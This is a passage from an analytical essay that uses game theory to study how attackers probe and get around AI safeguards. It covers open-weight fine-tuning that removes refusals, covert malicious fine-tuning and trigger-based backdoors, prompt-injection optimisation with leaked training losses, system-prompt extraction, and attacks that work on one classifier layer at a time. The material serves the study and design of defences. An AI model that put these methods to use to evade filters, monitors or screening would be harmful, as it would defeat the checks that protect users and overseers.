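Conitzer's leader must be unable to go back on her commitment. A company that runs its own chat service is only loosely bound in this way. Hadley (2026), in *Guardrails Under Test*, points out that such a company can update, restrict or withdraw its model and can see who is using it for what, whereas nobody can recall published weights. The developer can publish a safer version later, but attackers can keep using whichever released version is weakest.

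The developer can therefore only make changes before publication. The Chinese company Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Thinking Machines recommends a longer process in which a developer first gives a limited group access to a hosted model, then opens it to the public under monitoring, and publishes the weights only if the evidence from both stages supports doing so.

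A developer that releases a model's weights has the disadvantages of letting attackers observe its defences but gets almost no deterrence in return, even though an irrevocable commitment that everyone can inspect sounds ideal for a leader. The provider in the earlier safeguard example gained from being observed only because attempts had a downside for the attacker, and an attempt on a downloaded model takes little more than computing time.

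### Changing the model as well as watching it

A follower in the standard game chooses a column after the leader has chosen a row. A downloader can also rewrite the row, by training the model further (fine-tuning) or editing its weights directly. Let $w$ be the published weights, $h(w, x)$ the harm an attacker can do with the reply to prompt $x$, and $R(w, b)$ the set of models he can make from $w$ with a budget of $b$. An attacker who only observes the model can achieve

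$$\max_x h(w, x),$$

while one who can also alter it can achieve

$$\max_{w' \in R(w,b)} \; \max_x h(w', x).$$

An attacker who can modify a model's weights can get at least as much harmful output from it as he could from the published version, because he can always leave the weights unchanged. A developer who tests only the published version measures only what an attacker can get without modifying the model.

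*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) makes this criticism of earlier open-weight releases and describes what OpenAI did instead before publishing its model gpt-oss. OpenAI took the role of an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not train such a model from scratch but could train an existing one much further. Extra training that rewarded compliance cut refusals of unsafe requests to nearly 0%, and the model kept its ability on a general science test.

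OpenAI also trained the model to do as well as possible in biology and hacking. On one set of biology questions, the version meant for release scored zero because it refused to answer, while the version with the extra training beat the human experts' baseline. That version still fell well short of experts on another test, which involved finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

OpenAI used o3, a closed model that it rated below its own threshold for high risk, as a yardstick. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's biology tests, by one point, and did worse in hacking. On four outside biology tests, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model, with web browsing. Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing gpt-oss would add little to the risk from models people could already download. (They didn't give the rival open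 models the same extra training, so if anything they underestimated what attackers could already do.)

Thinking Machines ran a similar test on its own models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, in 2026. It fine-tuned versions to comply with harmful requests and found that they remained comparable to existing open-weight models on weapons and hacking tasks. The company concludes that refusal can't be a durable safeguard once the weights are public. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 seemed to resist jailbreak prompts better than other Chinese open-weight models. But it likewise says that people who run such a model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well it resists prompts.

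Both companies asked whether their release would make matters worse. This is a reasonable question for a single developer, but every release raises the baseline for the next one, so a series of models could all pass the test even if each was slightly more dangerous than the last. Thinking Machines itself calls a finding that a model doesn't advance the dangerous frontier "important but not sufficient".

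### Leaving the ability out

If attackers can train refusals away, a developer can try to keep the dangerous ability out of the model. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, removing hacking material from its training. The previous model, Kimi K3, had attempted offensive hacking tasks in a joint government evaluation by UK AISI and CAISI, and its safeguards did not stop it. Moonshot offered the new model through its own services at once and promised the weights by 4 November, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*.

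*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed the model getting better at hacking as training went on, although nobody was training it to hack. The company traced the skill to security-related text in its general training data and to security tasks used in reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks. To measure the effect, it tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model was given the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing.

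Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of these tasks and the released version solved 81%, so the failure rate doubled. But Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3%, so people who downloaded the new one still got a much better hacking tool. Moonshot's goal was relative to other models. It did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). By Moonshot's count, the rival open model DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, and the best closed models scored higher still.

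The two scores compare the models as Moonshot trained them. A downloader could train the released version further on hacking material, so its resistance depends on how much extra training it would take to restore the missing skill. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) measured this resistance in models whose developers had removed documents about dangerous biology from the training data. The filtered models resisted fine-tuning attacks for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. They also resisted better than the alternatives in every comparison but one, though some attacks that tampered with the activations worked surprisingly well.

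That figure comes from the defence's own developers. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing how well open models resist tampering, cites an earlier finding that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers find that the best defences withstand only several hundred. Removing only part of the biology data from training may also achieve little. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found no clear drop in biology performance compared with o4-mini, which was trained without that reduction.

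Filtering probably works better for biology than for hacking. Thinking Machines suggests that much dangerous knowledge in biology consists of particular experimental findings, which a model learns from particular documents and couldn't easily infer without them. Hacking overlaps far more with ordinary programming, which Moonshot wanted its model to remain good at. This may be why removing the data lowered the model's score by less than ten points.

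### The same weights behind a service

Many open-weight models are also available through chat services and other hosts. A hosted service may be quite different from the downloaded model, even if it runs exactly the published weights.

| | Downloaded copy | Hosted copy |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The user writes it | The host writes one and may hide it |
| Classifiers | Only those the user installs | The host chooses them and may hide them |
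| Sampling settings | The user controls them | The host decides what users can change |
| Attempts | Private | The host can record and limit them |
| Updates | The user can ignore them | The host can make them at any time |

*R1dacted* (2025), a study of censorship in Chinese models, found that official web chatbots blocked many prompts that the downloaded versions answered. The difference was especially large for QwQ-32B, which censored very little when run locally.

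Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, measured such a gap by sending the same test prompts to Moonshot's own service and to another company's servers, which ran the official weights without Moonshot's filter. The unfiltered copy refused 86.5% of unsafe prompts and 4% of harmless ones. On Moonshot's service, 98% of the unsafe prompts and 70% of the harmless ones went unanswered. Most of the harmless prompts returned an empty reply, which is why Agarwal blames a filter rather than the model. The comparison is imperfect because the model reasoned before answering on Moonshot's service but not on the other. Still, it illustrates how public weights can help someone study a hidden component, since if the model alone answers a prompt that the service blocks, something in the service must be responsible.

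A hidden system prompt can matter as much as a filter, even if the host didn't write it with safety in mind. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, prepared attacks on seven open models with no special system prompt. They then sent the same attacks again after adding a prompt that gave each model a personality, such as conscientious or extraverted. One attack on Llama-2-7B succeeded 2% of the time without a personality and 58% of the time with one. The success rate of another attack, on Llama-3.1-8B, fell from 54% to 2%. In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one of the five personalities made the attack more successful.

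An attacker who has the weights can therefore be badly wrong, in either direction, about how the hosted version will behave. All the services built on the same weights lie in one information set until he starts querying them. (An attacker can also study an open model as a surrogate for a closed one, with even less certainty that the results will carry over.)

The host's hidden defences protect only the traffic that passes through it. Few people own the hardware to run a model as large as Kimi K3, which has nearly three trillion parameters, but others can rent access from a company that doesn't filter the model, as Agarwal did. An attacker who only wants a forbidden answer may therefore not need to break the official service.

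### Kerckhoffs's principle

A host that hides its filters relies partly on secrecy, which cryptographers have long distrusted. Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in an 1883 article on military ciphers that a cipher system should not require secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy steals it. The only secret should be the key, which the users can change. Claude Shannon later stated the assumption as "the enemy knows the system". Designers can make this assumption without publishing anything.

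The eight-filter provider follows Kerckhoffs's principle when it publishes its probabilities and keeps the draw secret. The draw is its key, but it has only eight possible values, or three bits, so an attacker who can try all eight families is sure to get through. A modern cipher follows the same principle with a 128-bit key, which has about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possible values, so its users, unlike the provider, can safely let an attacker keep guessing.

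Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the model's own safeguards can't rely on secrecy. They have to work against an attacker who has everything the developer published and can experiment on it indefinitely.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, cite Kerckhoffs in arguing for tougher tests of defences. They say developers usually test a new defence against a fixed list of old attacks, or against an automated attack not adapted to that defence. They want defences tested against an adaptive attacker who knows the design, tailors the attack to it and has plenty of computing power.

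They distinguish three levels of access to the model itself. White-box access, as above, includes the weights and gradients. Black-box access with scores lets the attacker send any input and see the probability the model assigns to each possible output. At the lowest level, the attacker sees only the finished text or a final label. Knowledge of the defence's design is separate from these levels. An attacker might have read a paper about a filter without having its weights, or have the model's weights and know nothing about the filter in front of it.

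The team attacked 12 published defences using gradients, reinforcement learning, automated search and a competition with more than 500 human participants. Most of the defences address prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads on a user's behalf, but some address jailbreaks. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the papers that introduced them had reported attack success rates near zero.

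RPO, one of the jailbreak defences, adds a prompt optimised to block harmful requests. The gradient attack beat it 96% of the time, and reinforcement learning, in which an attacking model uses scores to improve its prompts, beat it 98%. In this case the gradient attack had no advantage over one that didn't need gradients. Reinforcement learning also beat Circuit Breakers, a defence that trains the model itself, every time.

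Four of the other defences were filters. Automated search succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. After each attempt, the search received the filter's confidence score as well as its verdict, which is more than a chat user would normally see. Nasr and colleagues warn that rates for different defences aren't necessarily comparable, because they tested each defence the way its original paper did. PIGuard's lower figure is therefore weak evidence that it is the best of the four.

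One objection is that few real attackers resemble the ones in these tests. Nasr and colleagues assume ample computing power throughout, and they say their aim is to find out whether a defence works rather than how hard it is to break. The human result also pools hundreds of people. On a subset of the tests, the participants together succeeded in every case and the automated search in 69%, but one person with limited time might not do as well. A defence that stops everyone except a well-funded team might be quite useful, but it would still count as broken under this standard.

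The attackers often didn't need all those advantages. The human participants had only limited information and feedback. MELON, a defence against prompt injection, runs the model a second time with a hidden dummy request and compares the two runs. An automated search that used no information about MELON still beat it 76% of the time, and the rate rose to 95% when the search used full knowledge of the paper and code. Nasr and colleagues also argue that a defence offers no real computational security if a day on a cluster of ordinary graphics processors is enough to overcome it, since an attacker can pay for that. Once one well-equipped attacker has found a prompt that works, others can copy it for free.

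They concede that filters are worth having because they can block unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. For open weights, the objection is mostly about what an attack costs, since everyone who downloads the model has white-box access and can switch off any separate filter. The objection is stronger for a hosted service, where the provider controls what attackers see and how often they can try. There, a test with a fully informed attacker can give an upper limit on the damage when the two sides' interests are opposed. But the test treats a defence that costs $10 to break the same as one that costs $1 million, and Nasr and colleagues leave to future work how cheaply their attacks could be run.

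## Fine-tuning services

Some companies train a closed model further on a customer's data and let the customer use the result, while the weights stay on the company's servers. A business might use such a service to make a model write in its house style or sort complaints. Unlike a chat user, an attacker who uses the service can change the model's weights, and so how it behaves, but knows far less about the model than someone who has downloaded it.

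### What the customer sends and gets back

The customer uploads a file of example prompts, each paired with the reply the model should learn to give. The provider then trains a private variant of its model on the file. *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (Halawi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes four ways the provider can protect itself: reject harmful files, mix in examples of safe behaviour, test the variant before releasing it, and filter its inputs and outputs once the customer is using it.

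| Step | What the customer sees | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Acceptance or rejection, sometimes with reasons | The screening rule |
| Training | Progress and statistics such as the loss | The weights, the training method and any safety examples mixed in |
| Testing | Whether the variant passed | The test and the pass mark |
| Use | The variant's replies | The weights and the rules of any filter |

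The loss measures how little probability the model assigns to the replies it is being trained to produce, so it falls as training succeeds. Some services show more than the loss. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies a way of grading replies, and Microsoft shows the customer sample replies and their grades at intervals during training.

Providers also differ in how they explain a rejection. OpenAI's message, which a customer posted in *Fine-tuning blocked*, gives as the reason that the file "contains too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies" or tries to produce outputs that do, without specifying the examples or policies. The customer had already run the whole file through OpenAI's public moderation model at a very strict setting, and it had flagged nothing. Another customer, in *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, had a similar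 experience and asked whether there was a hidden threshold. Microsoft's message is more specific. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, Ayala (2025) reports receiving one that identified violence as the problem and included a count of 70 and line numbers.

The safety test on a finished fine-tuned model can change without notice. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer retrained with the same settings on a file that had passed before, but the new model failed, and the customer had to ask on a forum whether OpenAI had changed something. Researchers outside OpenAI also can't tell what safeguards it adds during the fine-tuning process. For this reason, *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) draws few conclusions about fine-tuning itself from its tests on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.

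### A different game from chat

In chat, the provider commits to a policy and the attacker looks for a prompt that defeats it. A fine-tuning provider instead commits to a rule for turning data into policies, so the attacker's data helps determine the policy he later faces.

Let $r$ be the provider's rule, which covers screening, training, testing and filters. Let $A_r$ be the set of datasets that get through screening and testing, and $T_r(w, D)$ the variant that the provider makes from its base weights $w$ and dataset $D$. An attacker who knew the rule could achieve

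$$\max_{D \in A_r} \; \max_x h(T_r(w, D), x),$$

where $h$ measures harm as before, but counts only replies that get past the filters. Someone training a downloaded model privately faces a similar problem, but only his budget limits what he can make. Here the provider chooses $A_r$.

The attacker doesn't know $r$ when he uploads his data. The braces in this game tree show which rules he can't tell apart at each of his moves.

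```
Provider fixes its rule
└─ Attacker uploads a dataset                  {every possible rule}
   ├─ Rejected: he revises it or gives up      {rules that reject this dataset}
   └─ Accepted: provider trains and tests
      ├─ Fails test: he revises or gives up    {rules under which it fails}
      └─ Passes: he sends prompts              {rules that would give the same

statistics and replies so far}
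```

The attacker's first upload and the provider's choice of screening rule are simultaneous moves in the game-theoretic sense, because each side chooses without knowing the other's choice. The game then becomes partly sequential, because each result rules out some of the possible rules. Suppose the provider uses one of two equally likely rules, and each blocks a different one of the attacker's two harmful datasets. He gets through half the time with one upload and always with two, because he learns from a rejection which rule he faces and can then upload the other dataset.

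A rejection may also cost the attacker very little money, since Microsoft doesn't charge for jobs that fail because of harmful training data. A provider that closed an account at the first rejection would limit this attacker to a one-in-two chance, but it would also shut out honest customers like those on OpenAI's forum.

A fine-tuning provider sees the whole dataset before training, which gives it much more information than a chat provider has about a user's plans. But it doesn't know what the dataset is for, and a malicious file may look just like a benign one. The attacker can also train a variant that misbehaves only under conditions he has chosen, which the provider doesn't know.

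### What training statistics reveal

A customer can use a loss value to learn about the original model as well as the variant. If training hardly changes the model, the reported loss shows roughly how likely the original was to give a particular reply to a particular prompt. An attacker can use these likelihoods to see which changes to a prompt make the reply he wants more likely. For that reason, several vendors had already restricted access to them in their models' ordinary interfaces.

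In *Fun-tuning*, Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025) found that the loss reported by Google's fine-tuning service for its Gemini models tracked the model's own probabilities almost perfectly for long replies. For short replies, the loss was noisy but still useful. They used the loss to strengthen 40 existing prompt injections.

| | Gemini 1.0 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Success of the original injections | 42.5% | 27.5% |
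| After a search guided by random numbers | 61.3% | 43.8% |
| After a search guided by reported losses | 82.0% | 65.3% |
| Training jobs per injection | 90 | 90 |
| Hours per injection | 15 | 60 |

As a control, the random-number search shows that trying many variations helps even without any information, and that the losses added about 21 percentage points on each model. All the attacks together cost less than $10, because Google wasn't charging for training jobs at the time.

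The attacker in this experiment uses the fine-tuning service only to measure the base model, then attacks other people who rely on that model to read their email or documents. A provider therefore can't judge what an interface reveals by looking at that interface alone. Someone with access to two interfaces can distinguish any two configurations that look different through either one, so withholding probabilities from one interface achieves little if another returns a close substitute.

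Labunets and colleagues told Google about the problem in November 2024, and Google changed the service in April 2025. It set a minimum learning rate (the size of each adjustment in training), so customers could no longer run training that left the model almost unchanged. It also made the service process at least four examples at a time, so each reported loss covered several examples instead of one. OpenAI had raised its own minimum learning rate around January 2025, though Labunets and colleagues hadn't reported anything to it. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) still treats leakage from these interfaces as one of four main lines of attack on fine-tuning services.

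### Reporting less

A small example shows the effect of averaging. An attacker has eight candidate prompts. Exactly one works, and each is equally likely to be that one. The working prompt would have a loss of 1, and the others would each have a loss of 3. An honest customer has eight training examples, one of which has an unusually high loss because it contains a mistake.

| What the provider reports | What the attacker can't tell apart | Chance that his first choice works | Examples the honest customer may have to check |
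|---|---|---|---|
| The loss for each example | Nothing | Certain | 1 |
| An average for each group of four | The four prompts in one group | 1 in 4 | 4 |
| One average for all eight | All eight prompts | 1 in 8 | 8 |
| Nothing | All eight prompts | 1 in 8 | 8 |

With groups of four, the attacker sees average losses of 2.5 and 3, so he knows which group contains the working prompt but not which prompt it is. The eight possibilities, which he could tell apart when he saw every loss, now form two information sets of four. A single average for all eight is 2.75 whichever prompt works, so it doesn't help him find it. More training jobs would give him more averages, so in practice coarser reporting mostly means he has to pay for more jobs to get the same information.

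A single overall average is much more useful to an honest customer than no statistics. It shows whether training is still making progress, though it doesn't help the customer find the faulty example. Without any statistics, the customer has to pay for the finished variant and try it out to discover that the training went wrong.

The minimum learning rate could also make training worse for honest developers. Labunets and colleagues point out that the best rate depends on the size of the dataset, and that low rates often make training more stable. They doubt that providers can solve the problem by restricting such settings, because honest developers need the same fine control that attackers exploit.

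Rejection messages involve a similar trade-off. Microsoft's line numbers let an honest customer find and fix the offending examples, but an attacker can use them in the same way. OpenAI's single message gives an attacker less information, but honest customers have to guess which examples caused the rejection.

Economists and computer scientists study this problem as strategic classification, in which people such as loan applicants adapt to the rule that will judge them. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) defines the "price of opacity" as the extra error a decision-maker makes by hiding the rule, and gives a condition under which this price is above zero. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) considers people who can't see the current rule and respond to an average of past ones. Hiding the rule can then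 multiply the bound on the decision-maker's mistakes by $1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is higher the longer people keep reacting to old rules. This factor is ten when $\gamma = 0.9$. These models fit attackers less well than honest customers trying to get a file accepted, but a provider has to screen both with the same rule.

### Judging each example alone

Screening became common after researchers showed how easily fine-tuning removes safeguards. In early work that Stanford HAI summarised in January 2024, researchers overrode many of these safeguards with ten openly harmful examples and $0.20 of training on OpenAI's service. Later that year, Halawi and colleagues got past screening with a dataset in which no single example looked harmful. Their fine-tuned GPT-4 behaved normally in plain English but followed 99% of harmful requests in disguised form. Neither safety tests nor filters on its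 inputs and outputs caught it.

Halawi and colleagues expected attackers and defenders to keep overtaking each other. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, argue that a defender who judges each example alone can't succeed. Suppose a malicious dataset consists entirely of examples an honest customer might have sent. A screen that checks them one at a time must either accept them all or turn away honest customers too. The harm lies in a pattern across the examples, just as it takes many tosses to show that a coin is biased.

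Davies and colleagues trained OpenAI models to answer multiple-choice questions that the company's policies forbid. OpenAI's screening accepted the data, and a variant of GPT-4o answered 98.4% of held-out questions on explosives correctly. The researchers then added two monitors of their own, one for policy violations and one for anything suspicious. The best version of their attack still scored 96.7%, while the two disguises from Halawi and colleagues' 2024 work fell to 16.4% and 34.4%. Monitors can therefore catch the 2024 attacks, partly because the disguised messages look odd. Davies and colleagues also found that a different model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, could decode those messages and recognise them as harmful.

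A choice among four answers conveys at most two bits of information, which is far less useful to a criminal than written instructions. Davies and colleagues describe how an attacker might get longer answers, but they didn't test this method, and they don't think their attack is the most practical one.

Examining many examples together should in principle reveal the pattern, but training files can be very large, and an attacker can spread the pattern more thinly or bury it in harmless data. Davies and colleagues found that a model could still learn the pattern when they spread it over nine times as many variations.

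Another approach, used in *GradShield* (2026), is to score each example by how training on it is likely to affect the model's safety, rather than by how it reads. These scores were generally higher for harmful datasets than for harmless ones, even when the harm was implicit. OpenAI's moderation scores, by contrast, completely failed to separate one implicitly harmful dataset from harmless data. Changing the surface of an example can also easily mislead moderation. In *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026), the moderation model LlamaGuard flagged 87 of 100 openly harmful examples but only 7 of 100 harmful ones that the researchers had optimised.

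### Testing the variant

A provider can also test the variant after training it. Standard safety tests often miss malicious variants, because many misbehave only when prompted in a way the attacker chose. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, therefore gave an AI agent access to the training data, the variant and the original model, and asked it to rate the risk. They ran 20 audits on each of eight malicious and five harmless variants.

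The agent caught 56.2% of the malicious variants when it had its full set of tools and a threshold at which it wrongly flagged 1% of the audits of harmless variants. It caught 19.4% with only a standard safety test, and 1.4% when it could only question the models. The provider can see all the training data an attacker submits, and this helped the agent because the data often contained clues about how to make the variant misbehave.

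Even a 1% false-positive rate is a problem when nearly all customers are honest. If 100 of every 100,000 jobs were malicious, an agent with these rates would flag about 56 of them along with 999 honest ones, so only about one flagged job in 19 would be an attack. A provider could use the flags to choose which jobs to examine more closely, but rejecting every flagged job would mostly punish honest customers.

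The provider can also look inside the variant, which the customer can't do. According to *CANARY* (2026), harmful fine-tuning leaves traces in a model's internal states before it shows up in the model's replies. In *Trojan-Speak*, Sel, He and colleagues (2026) found that filters which read only text aren't enough against an attacker who can fine-tune. Their larger models evaded such filters more than 99% of the time while losing less than 5% of their ability, compared with over 25% in earlier attacks. Monitors of internal states helped substantially. A fine-tuning customer can't switch such a monitor off, as someone who had downloaded the model could, or see whether it is running.

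### Who can still fine-tune

OpenAI is closing its self-service fine-tuning in stages. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never used the service could no longer start after 7 May 2026. On 2 July, the company stopped accepting new jobs from organisations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create jobs until 6 January 2027 and can use their fine-tuned models until OpenAI retires the underlying models. OpenAI has scheduled the fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano for removal on 23 October 2026.

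Microsoft sells access to some of the same models and has kept fine-tuning open for longer. In February 2026 it announced on its blog that it was extending fine-tuning of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini for current customers (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*). Google offered fine-tuning of Gemini in April 2025, and Amazon offered it for one of Anthropic's models, according to Labunets and colleagues.

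The published descriptions of screening are brief. OpenAI's *Safety checks* states that it runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models. According to Microsoft's documentation, the company screens training data for several types of harm above a set severity, then tests the fine-tuned model for harmful replies before the customer can deploy it. Attackers can learn from these descriptions that there will be a test, but not what would pass it.

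OpenAI's restrictions also change what an attacker has to lose. In the earlier safeguard example, the provider could deter an attacker only if he stood to lose enough with each attempt. When anyone could sign up, an attacker whose account OpenAI closed might have opened another. Now new organisations can't get access, so an existing customer who loses it can't easily replace it. That should deter customers who value their access, but not an attacker who is content to train an open-weight model instead.

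## What a chat service reveals about hidden prompts and classifiers

Most people who attack a closed model type messages into a chat window or send them from a program through the provider's API (its interface for software developers). Unlike fine-tuning customers, they can't change the model, and they see almost none of the defence stack. But they get a response to every message, and they can learn something about any hidden component that affects the response.

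### Parts and signals

On a typical service, an input classifier first checks each message. The model then reads the message together with the system prompt and writes a reply. An output classifier checks the reply, either before the user gets it or while the model is still writing. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) divides the process into six stages, which include the model's training and steps that rewrite the message or the reply. It defines black-box access as being able to send queries and read the resulting text, without seeing weights, gradients or word probabilities.

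Some services return a little more than text.

| What the user receives | What the user can rule out |
|---|---|
| A complete answer | Configurations that would have blocked this exchange |
| A refusal | Configurations that would have answered |
| An error code that only the input classifier produces | Configurations whose input classifier would pass this message |
| A refusal that arrives before the model could have written anything | The same |
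| A reply that breaks off partway (without a fault or a length limit) | Configurations that check only finished replies |
| Token probabilities | Models and system prompts that would give different probabilities, even if they would produce the same words |

A strictly black-box attacker gets only the first two rows. Let $C$ be the set of configurations the attacker considers possible, and $o(c, x)$ everything he receives when he sends message $x$ to configuration $c$. If he receives $o^*$, the configurations still possible are

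$$\{c \in C : o(c, x) = o^*\}.$$

Two configurations are indistinguishable if $o(c, x) = o(c', x)$ for every message he is able to send. An extra signal, such as an error code, can only split these sets further. (The formula assumes that a configuration always responds to the same message in the same way. When replies vary at random, most observations make a configuration less likely without ruling it out.)

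### Hidden system prompts

Providers hide the system prompt from the user, but the model receives it as text in the same context as the user's message. The model predicts each word of its reply from everything in that context, so it can repeat a sentence from the system prompt as easily as one from the user. A provider can train or instruct the model to keep the prompt confidential, but neither method is reliable.

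In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) used an automated agent to try to recover the system prompts of 41 commercial models in January 2026, with up to 20 attempts on each. They report success with all 41, including 33 that needed only a single direct request. Models with unpublished weights took 4.8 turns of conversation on average, compared with 2.4 for open-weight models.

Zheng and colleagues counted an extraction as successful if repeated attempts recovered texts with similar meanings. They represented each text's meaning as a list of numbers and required an average similarity of at least 0.7 between the lists. The agent recovered the actual text of the prompt from only one model, xAI's Grok. In 29% of cases it recovered a detailed paraphrase with specific rules, and in 68% it got little more than the model's name and general aims such as being helpful and harmless.

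A model might well describe itself in those general terms whatever its system prompt contained, since developers train models to talk about themselves that way. Getting the same answer from repeated attempts doesn't guarantee that it's accurate either. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong company as their developer, and six of those never named the right one, however the researchers asked.

The more convincing evidence comes from prompts that Zheng and colleagues could check against another copy. xAI publishes Grok's system prompt on GitHub, and the version they recovered from Grok 4.1 Fast had a similarity of 0.89 to it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, output all 6,973 tokens of its instructions at the first request. Other researchers had already extracted its prompts from the software that users install, and for one of its subagents the two versions had a similarity of 0.94.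 The coding tools from Google and OpenAI are open source, so their prompts are public. The recovered versions had a similarity of 0.87 for Google's Gemini CLI and 0.67 for OpenAI's Codex CLI.

Zheng and colleagues also gave four leading models prompts that they had written themselves, and tested two ways of protecting them.

| Protection in the system prompt | Average similarity of the recovered text |
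|---|---|
| None | 0.719 |
| An instruction not to reveal it | 0.676 |
| A detailed description of known extraction techniques | 0.587 |

The simple instruction reduced similarity by only 6%, and the detailed description reduced it by 18%. With Claude Opus 4.5, the simple instruction slightly raised the score. These scores measure similarity, not the share of the prompt that the agent recovered. Two prompts that differ in one sentence can score close to 1, even if that sentence contains the exception an attacker needs.

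### Wording and effect

A system prompt matters to an attacker only through its effect on the model's replies. If two prompts led to the same reply to every message, knowing which one was in use would not help him. A provider that hides the prompt's wording withholds a description of the model's behaviour, but the attacker can still sample that behaviour by sending messages, because the prompt influences every reply.

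Knowing the prompt's wording can still save an attacker time. Suppose the prompt forbids a subject with one exception, which could be any of eight possibilities. An attacker who can't read the prompt needs 4.5 attempts on average to find the exception, while one who can read it needs one. Zheng and colleagues worry about this kind of use and describe prompt extraction as reconnaissance for a later attack.

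However, a system prompt's wording may be a poor guide to what the model will do. Park and colleagues' system prompts only described a personality, yet some made attacks far more successful. An attacker could hardly have predicted this from reading the prompt, but could have discovered it by sending the attack.

### Blocked or not blocked

A separate classifier has no instructions that the model can repeat. It scores each exchange, and the service blocks any that score above a threshold. A user who sees only whether the service blocked an exchange gets at most one bit of information from each query.

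He usually gets less than that. In the eight-filter game, an attacker who tries one family of attacks expects to fail seven times in eight, so he learns little when he does. The average information in the result is

$$-\tfrac{1}{8}\log_2\tfrac{1}{8} - \tfrac{7}{8}\log_2\tfrac{7}{8} \approx 0.54 \text{ bits},$$

and he needs three bits to identify the filter.

A service with several layers of defence reveals more about them if users can see which layer blocked a message. Suppose an attacker sends one message to a service with an input classifier, a model and an output classifier. He thinks each layer is as likely to stop the message as to let it through, independently of the others. There are then eight equally likely combinations of what the layers would do, and he gets an answer in only one of them.

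| What he sees | What he can conclude | Combinations left |
|---|---|---|
| An answer | All three layers let the message through | 1 |
| A refusal that looks the same whichever layer is responsible | At least one layer stops it | 7 |
| A refusal from the input classifier | The input classifier stops it, and the other two might or might not | 4 |
| A refusal from the model | The input classifier passes it, the model refuses, and the output classifier might or might not stop an answer | 2 |
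| A refusal from the output classifier | Only the output classifier stops it | 1 |

The attacker again learns 0.54 bits on average when all refusals look the same, but 1.75 bits when he can see which layer caused the refusal.

An attacker who can see which layer stopped him can also work on one layer at a time. Suppose there are three layers, each of which he can pass with only one of eight disguises, and that his choice for one layer doesn't affect the others. If every layer gives the same refusal, he may have to try all 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 combinations. If he can see which layer stopped him, he needs at most 8 + 8 + 8 = 24 attempts, because he can keep each disguise that works while he looks for the next.

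### Seeing which layer is responsible

McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, distinguish three levels of access to layered defences. At the lowest, the attacker knows only that something blocked his query. At the next, he can tell which component blocked it, and at the highest he can query each component separately. They found that the API for Claude Opus 4 disclosed which component had blocked a query. GPT-5 didn't disclose this directly, but an attacker could infer it over successive queries from side channels (incidental signals such as timing).

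To measure how much this matters, they built their own service from an open-weight model, Qwen3-14B, with one classifier screening inputs and another screening outputs. They favoured the defence by setting the classifiers to block 15% of harmless requests, far more than most companies would accept. The strongest existing attack they tried never succeeded on a set of clearly harmful requests. Their own attack, which used information about which layer had blocked each attempt, succeeded on 71% of them. This attack took 507 hours of computing on H100s, which are high-end AI chips.

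They then prepared an attack on a different set of classifiers they fully controlled, and used it against the original service. It succeeded on 33% of the requests and took only 15 hours of computing. The two attacks also differed in other ways, so the difference between 71% and 33% doesn't measure the value of seeing the layers. To save time, the researchers also chose the best candidates for the second attack by testing them on the target's individual components. An outsider who sees only uniform refusals couldn't do this.

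McKenzie and colleagues recommend making all refusals look alike, for example by having the model write the refusal when a classifier blocks something. They also suggest running each message through every stage, even after one stage has flagged it, so that attackers can't learn anything from the delay. This should add little computation if the service blocks few messages. But with uniform refusals, an honest user whose chemistry question is blocked can't tell whether to rephrase it or complain about a faulty filter. The same problem arose with the rejection messages from fine-tuning services.

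### Recognising a guardrail

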